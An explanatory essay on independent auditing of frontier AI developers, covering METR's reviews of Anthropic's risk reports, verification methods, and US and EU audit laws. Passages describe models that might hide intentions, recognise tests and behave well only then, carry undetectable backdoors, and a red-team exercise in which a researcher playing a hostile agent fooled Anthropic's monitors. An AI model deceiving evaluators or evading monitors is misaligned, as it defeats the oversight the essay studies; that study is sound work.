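The United States lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work on behalf of the FAA. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had not classified this fault as catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it, so the limit of one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures did not apply. Brundage and colleagues treat the crashes as a warning against excessive self-certification and deference to a manufacturer under commercial pressure.

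An outside certificate can be just as wrong as a self-issued one. In January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed about 270 people. The mine's owner, Vale, had hired the inspection company TÜV SÜD, which had certified the dam as stable months earlier.

Unlike the Gujarat trial, the two disasters can't be used to measure the effect of independence, because each is a single case with several causes. But Brumadinho shows that bringing in another company is not enough. The certifier may depend on the client for future work, or may be honest and still get the engineering wrong. Assigning inspectors at random would reduce that dependence but would not prevent engineering mistakes.

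### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The clearest public record of outside review in AI comes from METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own that could lead to a later catastrophe. METR examined that argument in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits. METR did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

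| | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About ten weeks | Two weeks to a first draft | About seven weeks |
| Access | The unredacted report, an internal review, written answers and one formal employee interview | The unredacted report, an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | A confidential supplement, the questions of a staff survey and summaries of follow-up conversations |
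| Main doubts | The model might hide bad intentions without writing them down | The model might recognise tests, and little evidence set a limit on its abilities | The staff survey was too weak to support the claim |
| METR's verdict | Risk very low | Risk very low but not negligible | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| Publication | Anthropic checked for confidential material and changed nothing | Anthropic could veto it; METR reworded one point | Anthropic could veto it; no redactions |

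An honest company can be mistaken about its own training, and an outside reviewer's questions can sometimes prompt it to check again. The 2025 review improved the evidence in this way, as well as checking it. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which can make a model harder to monitor. Anthropic first replied that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

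METR also wanted to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It interviewed only one before publishing, and found no substantial inconsistency. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. At this level of access, reviewers still rely heavily on what the company tells them.

The survey in the review of automated research shows how weak evidence can look strong in a summary. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR found several problems:

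- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50 per cent", so even a unanimous answer was compatible with a 49 per cent chance.
- The survey told employees that Anthropic would use it as a main input for ruling out the capability.
- Five employees at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but did not do the same for employees whose answers were reassuring.
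- One of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had no basis for counting that person among those who said no.

METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests, and months of public use without credible reports of such automation, supported that conclusion.

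METR published its views on Opus 4.6 weeks after the model's release, so an unfavourable review could have embarrassed Anthropic or led it to withdraw the model, but could not have prevented the release. Another weakness was that Anthropic could veto publication, although it did not. Anthropic had at least let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so a missing review would have raised questions. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information.

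METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a wider assessment of the danger from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In announcing the results, METR (2026) said the companies had let it test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. METR also stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers cannot check that statement, but they learn more from it than from a redacted paragraph.

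In one part of this work, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI agent. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attack. METR concluded that current models, whose reasoning Anthropic can read, would find it very hard to do the same. This was independent testing in the forum's sense, and reading Anthropic's description of the monitors would probably not have produced the same finding.

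Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's models. A competitor has the expertise and a motive to find faults, but it also has a reason to be lenient if it expects leniency in return.

Developers still largely decide whether to invite outside scrutiny. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report.

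### The limits that auditors inherit

METR's reviews show that outsiders can find mistakes in a developer's evidence and identify conclusions that go beyond it, but their agreement doesn't make the evidence stronger. METR said its confidence about sabotage by Opus 4.6 depended partly on the weeks of public use that had passed without a major incident. Those weeks are reasonable evidence about common problems, but very weak evidence about a failure that might occur once in a century.

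Suppose that an honest reading of a developer's evidence puts the risk of catastrophe at no more than one in 1,000 per year. A sceptical reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the company's account is misleading, and that the risk would then be as high as one in 100. The reader should use a limit of

(0.95 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 0.01) = 0.00145

An audit that ruled out a misleading account would lower the limit to 0.001. Even a perfect auditor could not lower it further by re-examining the same evidence.

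Auditors can add evidence by running their own tests, but the rule of three also applies to them. If the developer and the auditor each complete 3,000 different tasks without seeing a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate falls from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 2,000. If the model recognises both sets of tests and behaves well only during tests, the second set adds no evidence of safety. A different method would help more than more tests, provided it does not have the same blind spot.

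An auditor with access to a model's weights can study its internal activity and retrain it to draw out hidden abilities, but could still miss the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

Financial auditors promise much less than a guarantee that there is no fraud, which is what the public thinks an audit provides. Accountants call this the expectations gap and have long struggled with it. A similar gap could open in AI if companies advertised that they had "passed an audit". The public might think this means a model is safe, when the auditor had found only that the company described its tests accurately. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, its level of assurance and anything the auditor could not examine.

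### Evidence that needs less trust

Some evidence lets outsiders do the checking themselves, so they don't need to know whether the developer is honest.

| Evidence | What outsiders can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable proof | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises | Whether the specification forbids the right things and the description matches the machine |
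| Cryptographic commitment | Whether a file has changed since the developer committed to it | Whether its contents were true or safe |
| Reproducible test | Whether the stated method gives the stated result | Whether the test resembles real use, and whether the model recognises it |

A developer can make a cryptographic commitment to a model file by publishing its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. This doesn't reveal the file itself. Changing one weight in the model gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same fingerprint. If the developer later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the file is the one the developer committed to.

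Commitments would also make it harder to change the rules after seeing the results. Before testing begins, an auditor could publish the fingerprint of a document containing the questions and the pass mark, then release the document afterwards. Developers could do the same with predictions. METR complained that Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 contained few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could do. A fingerprint would prove that Anthropic had made a prediction in advance, but a company could commit to ten different predictions and reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, the company would have to register every prediction with someone who would notice if it had made several.

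Reproducible tests need more cooperation. Models give varying answers to the same question, so two honest testers may get slightly different scores, and some tests contain dangerous information that nobody should publish. A developer that sees an auditor's private questions could also train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest a secure environment that hides the tests from the developer and protects the developer's model from the auditor. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with special processors, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

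### Checking the deployed system

All of this evidence could be sound and still concern the wrong system, because a developer might test one version of a model and release another, perhaps unintentionally. A fingerprint of the weights alone would not reveal changes to the instructions, filters or tools around the model, so a commitment has to cover those too.

An auditor can check that customers get the audited model by opening ordinary customer accounts and comparing the answers with that model's. If the company sent 5 per cent of requests to a different model, and the auditor could recognise its answers, 100 requests would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the company diverted only one request in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance. This method can't check models that the company uses only internally.

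Hardware can provide more direct evidence. Some processors can sign a statement of what software they have loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. If the statement includes the fingerprint of the audited system, an outsider can check that the processor is running that system. The outsider must trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip instead of the developer. Brundage and colleagues reserve a full system of this kind for AAL-4, which they did not consider feasible in January 2026.

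Auditors also have to find out whether other processors are running something else. Suppose a company has 100,000 processors and can account for the work of 97 per cent of them. The remaining 3,000 would provide about 1.1 million processor-days in a year, so they could secretly train a major model that takes 1 million processor-days, the equivalent of 10,000 processors running for 100 days.

If the deployed system matches the audited one, it does so only until the next change. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the model version, safeguards and form of release it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when any of these changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material. Auditors could never keep up if every small update cancelled a certificate, but adding a single tool can let a previously harmless model act on the internet.

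## Who must check frontier developers under current laws and agreements

Developers have so far largely decided whether to allow audits. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028. A law of this kind can require that a model be safe, that the developer have adequate evidence of safety, or only that the developer follow its own framework. Most current laws require only the last.

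### What the laws require

The American laws are state laws aimed mainly at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ calculations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. For each new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they are not required to use any.

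New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have required safety by banning the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban.

Illinois goes further than both by requiring an annual audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the law's most significant departure from the other two. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor must have relevant expertise, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company may require auditors to read them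 on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also get the redacted copy, and the company may keep its redactions even if the officials ask to see the report. The auditor can therefore see much more than the officials who enforce the law.

Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but defines these narrowly. Assuming the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, OpenAI would have had to report it under this definition only if the agents had used deception to subvert the company's controls. The deception would also have had to occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute each of these conditions.

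The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify them to the European Commission's AI Office and may proceed only if the risk meets them. They also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

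The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. If a developer's documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code.

| Law | What the developer must show | Who judges | Access | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | That it published a framework and followed it | The developer, then the attorney general | Public reports, and summaries of internal risks sent to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
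| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Nothing, since hiring a verifier is voluntary | A verifier or auditor that the developer chooses | Whatever the developer agrees to | No penalty for the developer; a verifier can lose its state designation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | That it published a framework and followed it | An auditor that the developer hires, then the attorney general | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
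| RAISE Act (New York) | That it published a framework and followed it | The developer, then state officials | Public reports and filings with the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| AI Act (European Union) | That it has assessed and mitigated systemic risks | The Commission | Documents, the model and, if necessary, its source code | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can restrict or recall the model |

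None of these laws sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Only the European law comes close to requiring adequate evidence of safety, because the Commission can reject a developer's evidence and take the model off the market. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could also face a European fine of $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But the Commission had held these powers for only four months in December 2026, and nobody can yet tell how strictly it will judge the level of risk a developer chooses to accept.

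The state laws carry modest fines, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three.

### How a weak framework could pass

Suppose an Illinois auditor examines a developer whose framework treats a model as dangerous for cyberattacks only if it breaks into at least nine of ten test networks. The developer's new model breaks into six. Many security experts would want stronger safeguards for such a model, but the framework does not require them, and the company releases it.

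The Illinois General Assembly requires a framework to describe how the developer defines its thresholds, but lets the developer choose them. The auditor can check that the developer published its threshold, ran the test as described, recorded the score correctly and had the right managers review it. If the developer did all this, the auditor can accurately certify that it has substantially complied with the law. The certificate would not mean that a model which breaks into six networks out of ten is safe to release.

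Suppose a more cautious rival sets its threshold at two networks out of ten. Its model breaks into three, and the company puts the required safeguards in place a week after release instead of before. The auditor should report a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The rival has broken the law and the first company has not, even though the rival has a less dangerous model and a stricter rule, so developers that foresee this outcome have a reason to promise less.

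The auditor has some leverage over the first company. A framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so if the company's threshold contradicts a standard it claims to follow, the auditor could report this. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The threshold is also public, so anyone can criticise it. But if the next model broke into nine networks, the company could raise its threshold to ten, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

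### California's voluntary verifiers

California is trying to improve the supply of AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. On 9 September 2026, the governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organisations", or IVOs. The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether applicants can assess risk, employ experts and stay free of control by the companies they examine. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. The law explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO.

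An earlier version of the bill offered developers more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that a court would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if its model held a certificate from an approved body when the harm occurred. The injured person would have had to rebut that presumption. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. This is fairer to victims, since nobody yet knows how reliable these certificates are, but it gives companies less reason to seek one.

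### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreement from developers. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Officials kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish it, since the public cannot judge a review without seeing its rules.

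On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

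The external auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", but the developer decides what they are intended to do, as in Illinois. A monitor designed to catch only the crudest attacks could therefore meet the standard. The Accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. None of the four commitments requires them to publish an auditor's findings.

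*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It also could not replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois will let developers comply through federal rules only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as its own.

The Accord does have some value because Meta and xAI, whose own frameworks vary widely in strength, have now publicly accepted that an outsider should examine their controls. The text also says it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days after Trump announced it, around the beginning of February 2027.

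### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than the Accord calls for. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

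These terms are much better than those of METR's earlier reviews, which Anthropic could have blocked. They followed a dispute about how much control developers should have over what outside reviewers publish. Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control, to protect their trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication of assessments, and disclose any limits on access.

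Anthropic gives its evaluators one of three tiers of access, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval but receive less information than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report.

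By December, METR had published findings from inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to host the team from Apollo Research. Both companies had begun to keep their promises, though Apollo's task is limited to four claims about OpenAI's models.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the arrangement falls short of that comparison. Large banks get whole teams and rotating staff, he says, whereas six people with employee-level access will spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents an employee receives, though he still prefers having them to having no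 one.

A second and more important difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order the bank to make changes. Anthropic chose METR, and under the terms it announced, METR can publish its findings but cannot stop a release.

### What developers want the law to say

Both companies say they want binding rules. In June 2026, Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and that governments should require technical testing of frontier models, as the FAA does for aircraft. Anthropic's policy framework from the same month states that "self-assessment is not enough", as quoted in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework would require every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

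Fathom compares this framework with two other proposals from the same few weeks: OpenAI's blueprint for governing frontier AI and the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill by a Republican and a Democratic member of Congress. Fathom has spent two years developing the IVO model, so it has a stake in the model's success.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Draft federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Qualified evaluators, with licensing and pooled funding | An auditor that the developer retains | Verifiers licensed by a federal centre |
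| What the federal centre sets | The safety outcomes | The audit method only | The safety outcomes |
| If the risk is unacceptable | Government can block or deter deployment | Government can advise | Attorneys general can ask a court to intervene |

The second row matters most for the Illinois problem. A developer can't pass by choosing a lenient threshold if the government sets the safety outcome. Setting only the audit method will make auditors measure compliance consistently, but it still lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

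In November, Amodei extended his proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and measures to pace frontier development as a whole. He writes that Anthropic has begun to follow these principles voluntarily.

OpenAI replied with its own proposal within hours. On 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building systems beyond each limit. None of the state laws requires developers to do this before they build a dangerous system. OpenAI had lost ground to rivals because of its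 own pause in September, and it argued that common standards would let companies be careful without falling behind.

The limits need a common measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a one in 20 chance has a perplexity of 20. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier, but he concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare.

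One reason is that models divide text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 20. Another predicts the whole passage equally well but divides it into 150 pieces. Its perplexity is

20^(100 ÷ 150) ≈ 7.4

so it looks far more capable although it is not. Laboratories could correct for this by counting letters instead of pieces, but perplexity also misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step, as Pachocki acknowledges. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot verify. The company also left open who would enforce the limits. Without an independent measurement and an enforcer, each developer would decide for itself when it had reached a limit and whether its safeguards were adequate.

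### The case against mandatory audits

The fee is the smallest drawback of mandatory audits. Even a $1 million audit would cost only 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois covers. A bigger drawback is that few people can judge a frontier model, and any who spend a month confirming that a company filed the right documents can't do harder work in that time. Companies also worry about leaks. Illinois lets them keep auditors on their premises and forbid copying, which reduces that risk but slows the auditors down.

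Capture is a more serious worry, because the Illinois developer chooses its auditor and pays for the work every year. Fees cannot depend on the result, but the auditor still has an interest in being hired again. Gujarat's factories also chose and paid their auditors, and a set of changes that included random assignment and a central fund made audits there more truthful. Illinois adopted none of these changes. Anthropic's call for pooled funding and for safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators addresses this weakness. The Gujarat results support changing how Illinois auditors get their work rather than abandoning audits.

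Auditors also need standards to audit against. Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few exist for frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for the same problem. The blueprint describes its legal structure in detail but depends on measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that mostly do not exist yet. California's criteria for verifiers are due on 1 January 2028, the same day the Illinois duty to hire an auditor begins.

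Waiting for mature standards would be a mistake, however. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without any new science. METR had no agreed standard when it found that Anthropic's staff survey was too weak to support the company's conclusion, and later auditors can build on published reviews like this one.

The hardest objection to answer is that the public may mistake a certificate of compliance with a lenient framework for a finding that a model is safe. Illinois requires the audit report to describe the auditor's method and the information reviewed, and California must publish a notice that it does not endorse any AI system, but few customers will read either. Illinois could reduce the problem by requiring auditors to say whether they think the developer's thresholds are adequate. Some would have to answer that they do not have enough evidence to judge, and the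 public would learn more from that published answer than from a certificate of compliance.
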